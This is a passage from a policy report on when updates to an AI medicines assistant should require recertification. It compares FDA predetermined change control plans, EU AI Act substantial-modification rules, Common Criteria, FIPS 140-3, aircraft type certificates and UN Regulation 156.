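- Modification protocol: how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks fixed in advance.
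- Impact assessment: the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, what they do in combination and how the tests keep the risks under control.

The FDA illustrates this with a hypothetical monitor that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided that the new version detects instability no worse than the original, within a non-inferiority margin. The retrained software passes the tests for both, so the maker updates the label and needs no new submission. In a second scenario, the retrained software can also predict instability before it starts. The maker needs a new submission to advertise this, because the plan didn't include the claim or a way to test it.

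The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Under a change plan, the maker still has to do as much testing, because the protocol should produce the same evidence that a new submission would have contained. The maker keeps the results on file instead of sending them to the FDA for review.

### What a plan cannot cover

The FDA wants a change plan to contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another model of scanner and adding an input such as the patient's age. The device's intended use must stay the same. The FDA will rarely accept a change in the conditions or patients the device is for, because it is hard to judge in advance whether the changed device would be safe.

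A maker will probably need a new submission for a significant change that is not in the plan, or for a planned change if the maker cannot follow its protocol. Releasing the change without a required submission would generally make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction.

When an update fails its tests, the maker must record the failure and keep the update off the market. Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change* that the final guidance makes an exception and lets the maker test again if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable if, say, a test file was corrupted, but a maker that looks hard enough for such causes could keep testing until an update passes by luck. For truthfulness certificates, the assessor should decide whether a failure justifies a second attempt.

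### Fibresolve, a device updated under its plan

Imvaria's Fibresolve analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024, along with a change plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, describe an update under that plan. The original version used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on version 1 if any of these is missing. They ran both versions on the same 300 patients:

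| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified, out of 83 | 34 | 37 |
| Patients without the disease whom it cleared, out of 217 | 188 | 191 |

The versions disagreed about ten patients. The published totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11). But the plan required only that version 2 meet the same minimum standards as version 1 and be less than 10 percentage points worse on each measure. It was well within that margin.

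The margin is generous. If the true share of sick patients identified fell by just under 10 points, the device would miss about eight more of the 83. In its plan, Imvaria based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance. A smaller original study would therefore have given a wider interval and a looser margin, even though knowing less about the original does not make an update safer. For the medicines assistant, a 10-point margin would allow the rate of false answers to rise from 3% to almost 13%.

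The same 300 patients were used in the study that supported the original authorisation. None of them was in the training data, but the developers already knew how version 1 had performed on them. The FDA asks manufacturers that reuse test data to explain how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for Imvaria, acknowledge that their study is not a new independent validation.

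### How many devices have plans

Few AI medical devices have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) looked for plans among 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. It found 43 (5.4%), according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share for 2024 alone: 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) had plans, more than half of them in radiology. The larger study covers an average of about 265 devices a year, so the 168 may not include every device authorised in 2024.

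One reason may be the work involved. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that a plan takes substantial effort at the start and doubted that it would always help makers release updates faster. Another reason is that a plan can only cover changes the maker foresees when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a proposal to add such plans to EU device law, notes that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot foresee their changes.

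The public can see only part of what the FDA has approved. Of the plans that Dabek and colleagues found, 90% had a publicly reported list of changes, 83% a protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. Of the notification plans, 70% used a change to the label or instructions and only 30% involved contacting users directly, so a hospital that does not reread the manual could easily miss an update.

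There is much less evidence on how well devices work after their updates. No study seems to have compared accuracy before and after updates across many plans. *AEGIS* points out that a gradual decline in accuracy is not a reportable event, so reports of harm to the FDA would not fill this gap. Recalls give some idea of how often AI devices fail in general. In a study of 950 AI devices, 60 had been involved in 182 recall events, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, according to the AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. These figures do not show whether devices with change plans fail more or less often than others.

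It is also unclear whether any authorised plan covers a model that generates text. Fibresolve only classifies scans, and the FDA's six hypothetical examples include ventilator software and a skin-lesion analyser but no chatbot.

Other countries are considering similar plans. In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published joint principles under which planned changes should be clearly defined and verifiable, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. The EU's AI Act has its own exemption for changes that a provider defines in advance.

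### A change plan for the medicines assistant

A plan for the medicines assistant could permit two changes during the 12 months after certification:

| Permitted change | Conditions | Test | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly refresh of the drug index | Only official leaflets; the same rules for dividing and ranking passages | Run 2,000 recent enquiries with the certified index and the new one; pharmacists mark the new answers that the refresh could have affected | At most 10 newly false answers, compared with the certified index |
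| Switch from 16-bit weights to a named 8-bit format | The same model, in a file whose hash is in the plan | Repeat the original test on 2,000 fresh enquiries | At most 83 false answers |

Everything else would need a new assessment. In particular, the plan would rule out:

- a new base model, which could change any answer;
- open web search, which would bring in sources that nobody has reviewed;
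- further fine-tuning, a new system prompt or a new group of users, such as vets.

A refresh could affect the answer to a question if the assistant retrieves different passages or the medicine's leaflet has changed. A program can find these questions, and pharmacists can ignore the rest as long as the same input always produces the same answer. The certified configuration therefore needs a temperature of zero and calculation routines whose results do not depend on batch size. An answer counts as newly false if it contradicts the current leaflets but the answer produced with the certified index agreed with the leaflets in use at that time. Pharmacists need to check the old answer only when the new one is false.

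The limit of 10 comes from the certificate's spare margin. The original test showed with 97.5% confidence that the assistant's error rate is at most 3.84%, which leaves 1.16 points for the refreshes. Ten newly false answers are 0.5% of 2,000, but the upper bound on their true share is about 1.15% after allowing for a year of monthly tests.

Suppose each refresh affects another 2% of enquiries. Pharmacists would mark 40 new answers in the first month, but up to 480 by the twelfth, because each refreshed index is compared with the certified one. At the usual 3% error rate, about 14 of those 480 answers would be false. If the assistant had answered all 14 of those enquiries correctly with the certified index, it would have exceeded the limit before the year was over. The pharmacy should therefore expect to need a new certificate after a year, perhaps sooner.

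The 8-bit switch needs a full test because a new number format can change the wording of most answers. An assistant whose true error rate stayed at 3% would almost certainly pass, while one whose rate rose to 4% would pass about two times in three. The test takes as much marking as the original certification, but the pharmacy and the host know the pass mark before they decide whether to switch. The result also becomes the starting point for later refreshes. If the 8-bit version gave 65 false answers, for example, it would have less margin, and the limit on newly false answers would drop from 10 to 6.

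The FDA's rule of keeping a failed update off the market does not work well for the index. If the pharmacy rejects a refresh, customers may keep receiving dose limits that the manufacturer has withdrawn. The plan should instead require the assistant to refer questions about the affected medicines to a pharmacist until a corrected refresh passes.

The certificate should state that the assistant has a change plan and should link to a list of the changes made so far, including those that failed. The FDA similarly recommends that a device's label mention its plan, so that users know an update may change how the device performs.

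### Differences between a device and a chatbot

Fibresolve's updates are easier to judge because it has one narrow task. It gives a yes-or-no answer, which Imvaria could compare with a diagnosis that doctors had established for every patient, usually with the help of a tissue sample. This is why Imvaria's plan could allow an entire second model. The medicines assistant answers in free text about thousands of products, and a new base model could introduce kinds of error that nobody had thought to test for. Its plan therefore has to be narrower than Imvaria's, even though a lung diagnosis may seem more serious.

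Controlling the software is a harder problem. Imvaria trains, tests and releases Fibresolve, so the FDA can hold it to its plan. The pharmacy usually rents its model, so the host could change the model unannounced and break the plan without the pharmacy knowing. The host would also have to sign the plan, agree to announce changes, and keep the certified version running for comparison. Facchini's survey of providers suggests that few would accept such terms, since none guaranteed by contract that a particular model would stay the same.

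The assessor also has much weaker powers than the FDA. It can withdraw a certificate, but it cannot seize a chatbot or inspect a host that refuses to cooperate. It would probably need to run its own random checks, using the methods for detecting from outside whether a model has changed.

Regulatory approval also does not guarantee good evidence. Researchers had evaluated only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026). A change plan can preserve the standard a product met at the start, but it cannot make up for a weak original test.

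The plan would work best if the pharmacy ran an open model on its own computers and could refuse any update the plan did not allow.

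## Legal thresholds for a substantial modification

A change plan covers only the updates that somebody foresaw. Under EU product law, other changes require a new assessment of the product if they amount to a "substantial modification". The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies this idea to AI systems. Its test does not mention truthfulness, but for some systems a change that reduces accuracy could meet it.

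### The AI Act's test

The Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assists in robotic surgery. Before selling such a system, its provider (the company that markets it under its own name) must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including the requirement for accuracy.

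Article 3(23) of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* reproduces, defines a substantial modification as a change that meets three conditions:

- It happens after the system has gone on the market or into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

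Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the law treats a substantially modified system as a new one, which must go through a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4). If another company made the change, that company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

Article 43(4) of the AI Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them in the initial conformity assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The FDA's change plans are similar, but the FDA reviews a plan before authorising it. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve the planned changes.

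### Older tests in EU product law

The AI Act's concept of substantial modification comes from general product law. According to Schnurr, the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules last revised in 2022, treats a modified product as new if it meets three conditions. First, the change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee. Second, the change creates a different hazard or raises the level of risk. Third, somebody then supplies the product or puts it into service. For example, replacing a kettle's plug with an identical one is a repair, but fitting a heating element twice as powerful could make the kettle a new product.

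The Blue Guide does not require the maker to repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. This rule is much harder to apply to a language model than to a kettle, because fine-tuning on one subject often changes answers on others, while changing a kettle's heating element leaves its handle the same. A leakage test of the kind Usama and Qadir propose could help the assessor identify which answers an update left unchanged, and so which test results to keep.

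The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, has a definition of substantial modification with the same structure as the AI Act's. Under draft guidance described by Schnurr, the questions are whether an update opens new routes for attack, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The final guidance, published in July 2026, includes 67 practical examples, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The guidance is not binding. The law's main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

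This test could produce a very different result for the medicines assistant than a factuality test would. Suppose the pharmacy chain offers the assistant as a phone app that the Cyber Resilience Act covers. Connecting it to web search could be a substantial modification even if its answers became more accurate, because an attacker could plant instructions on a page it retrieves. Fine-tuning that doubled the number of wrong doses in its answers would probably not count as a substantial modification, since it would create no new security risk.

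### Postponed rules and missing guidelines

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date do not have to meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly after that date. They must then meet all of them, including the conformity assessment. This gives providers a reason to avoid major updates, even ones that would make a system more accurate. The grace period applies to a whole type and model, so if one unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline, identical units sold later are also covered.

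Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no date for them. By early December 2026 it seemed to have published neither a draft nor a final version. It has published a draft on the earlier question of which systems are high-risk, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). That draft appeared on 19 May, after an initial February deadline, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

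### Updates that are hard to classify

Until those guidelines exist, Schnurr's paper is a useful guide to the borderline cases. He wrote it for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators, companies and universities. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave "support and/or input" to the series the paper belongs to. Those members bear no responsibility for the paper's contents, but companies that often update software would benefit from its advice that routine changes should normally need no new assessment.

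Several of his cases involve a shop chain that uses a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. In one, the human resources department regularly retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but the system may become slightly less accurate for some groups. A provider could have planned for this in the original assessment, but a plan to retrain every year is weak unless it also limits how far accuracy may fall for each group.

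In another case, the department uses a setting the vendor provides to lower the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. The medicines assistant could have a similar setting for how confident it must be before it answers. Suppose a stricter setting had made it decline 100 of the 2,000 certification questions, and it had given 60 false answers to the rest. If the pharmacy then relaxed the setting and the assistant answered those 100 questions, 30 of them falsely, the total would rise to 90 with no change to the model's weights, exceeding the 83 that the original test allowed.

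The vendor might also replace the underlying language model with a newer one that significantly affects accuracy. For Schnurr, whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the original assessment anticipated such an update or the exception for learning systems covers it. Providers can therefore choose how broadly to write that assessment, and a broad one could allow many later updates without another assessment. But a provider can foresee that a vendor will release a new model without knowing how that model will behave. The evidence on model replacements suggests that an assessment should cover a future model only if it also sets a test the new model must pass.

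Schnurr's hospital example shows why assessing each system separately may not be enough. System A estimates each patient's surgical risk. System C monitors patients after surgery and sounds an alarm sooner for those whom A rated high-risk. The vendor of A retrains it on more recent patients, under a plan declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly people improve. But C was validated with the old ratings. If A now rates some patients lower, C will sound the alarm later for them and may miss their deterioration. C hasn't changed, and the change to A probably isn't a substantial modification. A truthfulness certificate has the same weakness if another program uses the certified assistant's answers, so the certificate should name any such program and the assessor should test the two together.

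Providers often run live experiments in which they send randomly chosen users to a new version to compare it with the old one. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, and Schnurr finds it unclear whether such experiments count as development or deployment. Either way, if the host sends 10% of the pharmacy's customers to a new model, the certificate does not cover the answers they receive.

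Minor changes can also add up to a substantial one. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check for this, though he warns about the extra work for companies. The check is a sensible addition to his lenient approach to single updates. As with a certificate, it would work best by comparing the current model directly with the version originally assessed.

### Computing power as a threshold for general-purpose models

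The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The test for high-risk systems fits these models poorly because they have no single intended purpose. For general-purpose models, the question is when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold based on computing power, which *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes. If a modification uses at least a third of the computing power that went into training the original model, the modifier is presumed to be a provider. The threshold is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most powerful models). The Commission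 expects few modifiers to qualify as providers.

For a model of a given size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens the model processes. Suppose a developer trained the medicines assistant's model on 15 trillion tokens, and the pharmacy then fine-tunes it on 4,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, with ten passes through the data. The fine-tuning processes 20 million tokens, just over a millionth of the original training. The threshold would be 5 trillion tokens, 250,000 times as many. Yet Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth training, which used fewer than 4,000 message pairs, raised error rates by several times the assistant's margin.

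Computing power still has advantages as a threshold measure. A company can estimate it before training starts, without waiting for test results. The estimate does not depend on which questions an assessor chooses, and a company cannot retake a test until it passes by chance. The consequences of crossing the threshold are also modest for most models. Endal and colleagues explain that a modifier's duties mainly involve documenting the modification, so a threshold that spares thousands of small companies this work may be reasonable.

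Even for that purpose, the measure has practical problems. A modifier may not know how much computing power the original developer used. Endal and colleagues, who advise or run businesses that use AI, also note that modifications that need little computing power can greatly change a model's behaviour and risks. They cite a classification by Hacker and Holweg that treats fine-tuning and distillation as substantial, and changes to temperature, retrieval or instructions as probably insubstantial. That classification may suit the legal question of who provides the model, but it would be a poor guide to factuality, which a new system prompt or set of documents can also change.

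The broader test of "capabilities" might not catch a loss of factuality either. Most of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models kept their scores on a standard test of general knowledge, so a developer could argue that their capabilities had not changed. A truthfulness certificate therefore needs its own trigger, based on the model's answers. Computing power could serve as an extra trigger for very large updates, but low computing power should never exempt an update from testing.

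### Whether the Act would cover the medicines assistant

In the EU, the pharmacy's medicines assistant would probably not be high-risk if it only gave general information from official leaflets. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, education, credit and law enforcement, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), but not general advice about medicines. The pharmacy's main duty under the Act would then be to tell customers they were talking to an AI, which National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists among the rules for chatbots. The Act would not require a new assessment if an update made the assistant less truthful.

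The assistant might become a medical device if the pharmacy marketed it as a tool for working out a particular patient's dose. If device law then required an outside assessment, the AI Act would treat the assistant as high-risk from August 2028.

Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. If the instructions stated a rate of at most 5% false answers and an unplanned update raised the true rate to 6%, the statement would no longer be correct. The update would affect compliance, so there would be a strong case for calling it a substantial modification.

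An increase from 3% to 4% is harder to judge. The error rate would still be within the promised 5%, so the provider could say that compliance is unaffected. But customers would get a third more false answers, and the level of risk would arguably have risen under the Blue Guide's test. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no general maximum error rate. A provider that declared 10% instead of 5% would have more room for later updates, although a regulator could object that 10% is not appropriate for drug doses.

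The table applies the different tests to five changes. The second column assumes that the assistant is high-risk and that the law already applies.

| Change | Substantial modification under the AI Act? | Does the pharmacy become a model provider? | Truthfulness certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly leaflet refresh | Probably not, if the original assessment planned for it | No | Continues within the change plan's limits |
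| Switch to 8-bit weights | Only if it affects compliance and nobody planned for it | No | Needs the full test set out in the plan |
| Fine-tuning on 4,000 warm replies | Yes, if unplanned and accuracy falls below the declared level | Probably not; far below one third | Needs a new assessment |
| Host replaces the base model | Probably, unless the original assessment covered it | No; the pharmacy has not modified a model | Needs a new assessment |
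| Opening the service to vets | Probably, because the intended purpose changes | No | Does not cover vets' questions |

The pharmacy still has to find out about a change. Schnurr notes that the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. The Act does require the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance. The pharmacy would therefore have a stronger basis for demanding notice of model changes if its assistant were high-risk. For an ordinary chatbot, the pharmacy would have to negotiate for notice without help from the Act.

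### Fixed terms and US state laws

Giving a certificate a fixed term avoids arguments about which changes are substantial. New York City's Local Law 144 lets employers use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, and does not measure whether the tool's judgements are accurate. The audit's validity depends on its date, so a vendor could replace the model the day after an audit and employers could use the old result for almost another year. If a change is equally likely on any day between yearly audits, it will go unaudited for six months on average.

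Unlike rules that depend on reported changes, yearly tests eventually catch updates that the host concealed or nobody noticed. They also catch problems that arise without any update, such as new kinds of question or revised dose limits. The two approaches work well together. The AI Act limits certificates from outside assessors to four or five years and also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Colorado's AI law, in the form enacted in 2024, required companies using high-risk systems to reassess their effects at least once a year and within 90 days of an "intentional and substantial modification". The medicines assistant's certificate could similarly expire after a year or at the first change outside its plan, whichever came first.

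US state laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models, focus on catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and counts later fine-tuning towards that total. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law leaves much of the meaning of "substantially modified" to the companies, because the largest developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a change qualifies. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, also covered some models distilled from frontier models.

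Under California's law, a modification can lead to a new public report, but that report does not have to include the model's rate of false statements. A pharmacy whose host had moved to the new version would still have to measure that rate itself.

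## Recertification rules for security software, aircraft and vehicles

The AI Act's test for a substantial modification has no practical record yet. Certifiers of security products and aircraft have much more experience deciding which changes need a new assessment, and carmakers have had international rules for software updates since 2021. All three systems depend on identifying which parts of a product a change affects, and that step is the hardest to apply to a language model.

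### Minor and major changes under Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. Each certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) sets out what happens when the product changes. (A newer version dates from February 2024, according to CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025), the Swedish scheme's own procedure.) The main step is an impact analysis:

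1. The developer lists every difference between the changed product and the certified one.
2. For each difference, it works out which of the original evidence needs updating, such as the design documents, the user guide, the tests or the analysis of weaknesses.
3. It sends a report to the body that issued the certificate.
4. That body decides whether the effect on the original assurance is minor or major.

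After a minor change, the developer does most of the testing, the certification body publishes a short maintenance report, and the certificate also covers the new version. After a major change, an independent evaluator examines the product again, reusing results for the parts that have not changed. The new version then gets its own certificate and becomes the baseline for later changes.

CCDB warns that a change to a very small part of a product can have far-reaching effects on its assurance, that nobody can predict how far the effects of a bug fix will reach, and that several minor changes can add up to a major one. Japan's certification body, IPA, therefore tells developers to check the total change since the original certification as well as the latest change. Approved changes do not extend the certificate's life, according to IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*.

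One of CCDB's examples would be dangerous to apply to language models. At the lowest level of Common Criteria certification, a change to the source code can count as minor because it does not affect the evidence behind the certificate. By the same logic, an assessor who had never seen the medicines assistant's weights could treat retraining as a minor change.

CCDB has a separate re-assessment procedure for an unchanged product that faces new methods of attack. The evaluator repeats only the search for weaknesses, and a good result can extend the certificate if the owner publishes it. If the result is bad and the owner keeps it private, the certificate is no longer valid. A truthfulness certificate could use a similar procedure when the model stays the same but the official dose limits change.

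The public record of minor changes gives some cause for concern. *sec-certs* (2023), a study of security certificates, examined 25 maintenance updates to products with known vulnerabilities. One update left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual to keep it switched off. Another, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was certified. Several updates relied on the argument that a flaw lay outside the scope of the certificate, but the reasoning was in the impact analysis report, which normally only the developer and the certification body see.

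### Exact versions under FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is a US standard for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt and sign data. The *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, explains that a validation lists the exact version of the module and the environment in which a laboratory tested it. A user who modifies the module loses the validation. The vendor may move unmodified software to a compatible system and affirm that it still works, but NIST makes no claim about how it performs there.

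The manual has twelve routes for submitting new and changed modules. Four of them show how the response grows with the change:

| Change | Laboratory's work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code change that does not affect security | Confirms this and tests the requirements the change touches | Same certificate and expiry date |
| Fix for a published vulnerability | Confirms that nothing unrelated has changed and runs a reduced set of regression tests | Updated certificate with the same expiry date; the old version normally loses its validation |
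| Less than 30% of security features changed | Runs all the regression tests and applies the latest rules | New certificate, normally for five years |
| Larger change | Repeats the full validation | New certificate, normally for five years |

The 30% rule applies separately to several kinds of feature, including encryption algorithms, security services and self-tests. If a module offers ten security services, changing two is a 20% change, while changing four is a 40% change and requires full validation. An outside laboratory has to independently assess the effects of each change, whereas Common Criteria relies more on the developer's own analysis.

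### Choosing between a patched product and a certified one

When a vendor fixes a flaw, the original module keeps its validation, but the fixed one is not yet validated. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, updated August 2026) confirms this but strongly recommends installing the fix anyway. Until the laboratory and NIST finish their work, an organisation must choose between the validated version and the fixed one, which NIST calls a "dilemma" on the page for its project to automate validation. *SoK* (2026), a study of failures in Common Criteria evaluation, describes the same choice for operators of certified products.

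The wait can be long. One Intel module spent at least 341 days in NIST's queue in 2025 and 2026, including 250 days before review began, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. This is a single example, and NIST has a faster route for fixing published flaws. But the agency acknowledges that it has too few people to handle the volume and complexity of submissions, and in April 2026 it published a draft guide to automating the process.

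FedRAMP, the US government programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, provides the clearest evidence that the conflict is real. Agencies must use validated cryptographic modules and also install security fixes. FedRAMP (2025) concedes that doing both is sometimes impossible, and generally prefers a repaired module without validation to a validated one with known flaws. Cloud companies that follow this approach must submit major new versions for validation within six months of release. FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) goes further and lets even services in the most demanding class use updated versions of validated modules. None of these sources reports how many organisations kept running a vulnerable product to stay certified.

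The pharmacy chain would have the same problem if someone found that its certified assistant gave a dangerous dose for one medicine. FedRAMP would prefer to see a fix released at once and tested afterwards. That makes sense for a security patch that alters a few lines of code, but fine-tuning the assistant to correct one dose could make others wrong. The pharmacy would do better to add a filter that sends questions about that medicine to a pharmacist, then test a permanent correction before release. NIST allows something similar when a vendor can show that its published rules for using a module prevent the flaw from doing harm.

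### When a changed aircraft keeps its type certificate

A type certificate approves the design of an aircraft. Under US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules, a manufacturer needs a new certificate if a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again. Otherwise, the manufacturer can apply to amend the existing certificate. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or other characteristics that affect airworthiness.

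An amended design must in principle meet the safety rules in force when the manufacturer applies for approval. But older rules can still apply to part or all of the design if the change is not "significant", if the change does not affect the area in question, or if meeting the newer rules would be impractical or add little safety. A change is significant if, for example, it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. A manufacturer that fits a new engine therefore does not have to redesign a door to meet newer rules, provided someone first establishes that the engine does not affect the door.

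### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the original 737 in 1967 and approved the first 737 MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to the same type certificate. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down.

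During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and raised the amount it could move the stabiliser at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, according to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft. A false reading from a single sensor could now trigger the software, as happened on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down on both flights, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

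Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it in time. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser without reproducing the sensor failure that could cause the movement. In the accidents, the false sensor readings also set off several other warnings, so the pilots faced a much more confusing situation than Boeing had tested.

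The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined the certification. Its October 2019 report found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule on changed designs, and that the process worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or how pilots would respond. The panel also found that MCAS was not evaluated as a complete function in the documents submitted to the FAA, and recommended assessing each change in the context of the whole aircraft.

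Boeing's description of the change also mattered. The House committee quotes minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training, and discussed treating it as an addition to an existing system. A language model developer would have a similar incentive to call a large retraining run "routine maintenance".

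A new type certificate might not have prevented the crashes. Relying on one sensor would have been just as dangerous in a new aircraft, and the House committee also blamed commercial pressure, information that Boeing withheld and weak FAA oversight. The case shows that engineers can miss serious effects of a change even when they have detailed drawings and know what each part is for.

### Software identifiers for vehicles

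UN Regulation 156, which came into force in January 2021, covers software updates to cars and other vehicles. In the EU it has applied to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Authorities first assess the manufacturer's procedures for managing updates, and the resulting certificate lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must then determine whether each update affects an approved system, adds or alters functions, or affects other systems needed for safe driving.

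The regulation links software to approvals through an identifier called an RXSWIN, where X stands for the number of a UN regulation. Regulation 79 covers steering, for example, so the identifier for steering software is R79SWIN. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions covered by each identifier, with data for checking that nobody has altered them. An inspector can read the identifier electronically from the vehicle and compare it with the approval.

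The manufacturer must change the identifier when an update to the relevant software requires an extended or new approval. A new version of the music player would not normally change R79SWIN, while new lane-keeping software might. An unchanged identifier therefore shows only that the manufacturer decided that no update had required an extended or new approval, and the software may still have changed.

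### How well these methods suit a language model

Naming an exact version works well for a language model if the certificate lists the whole configuration, for example in a manifest of hashes. If a host moves the medicines assistant's files to a new type of chip, the certificate could follow the example of FIPS 140-3 and list the new set-up as "affirmed by the host, not tested". Customers would then know that the assessor had not checked whether rounding on the new chip changed any answers.

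Impact analysis works for some layers. A program can find the questions that a revised leaflet affects, as in the change plan, and a log records which answers used a dose calculator. But the assistant uses the same weights for questions about painkillers, kidney disease and opening hours. In Usama and Qadir's leakage tests, updates changed answers well outside the subject they were meant for.

Counting changed parts does not solve this. The assistant has seven layers, from weights to filters, so retraining it changes only one of them, or 14%. Retraining would therefore pass a 30% rule modelled on FIPS 140-3, although it could change any answer. An identifier modelled on RXSWIN has a related weakness, because it depends on separating relevant software from the rest. The pharmacy could safely exclude the colour of the chat window but would have to include every weight.

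An assessor has to rely on a regression suite when a model's weights change. The suite estimates the impact on the kinds of question tested but cannot identify every affected function. The 737 MAX investigation suggests also testing the new model while other parts of the system are failing. For example, the model may give the right dose when the correct medicine leaflet is available but invent one when the search fails. An assessor who tested only with a working search would miss this.

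Graded responses also suit language models, because a full test after every spelling correction would waste the pharmacists' time. However, the assessor should assign the grade for a new set of weights, based on measured changes in the answers. Decisions under Common Criteria and Regulation 156 depend heavily on the developer's own analysis. That is reasonable when engineers can trace the effects of a change, but the developer of a language model may honestly believe that an update is minor and be wrong.

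A public register is the easiest practice to copy. NIST's database shows whether a validation is active, historical or revoked and lists its past updates. NIST can also retire certificates on a fixed date, and it scheduled those issued under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to move to the historical list after 21 September 2026. To avoid the secrecy that *sec-certs* found in Common Criteria, a register for truthfulness certificates should also publish the reasons for accepting each change, how many answers changed and how many became false.

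Customers would still need to know which entry applied to the assistant they were using. The assistant could display a certificate number and version with each answer, just as a car can report its identifier through a diagnostic port. For a rented model, that number would need the same attestation as a hash.
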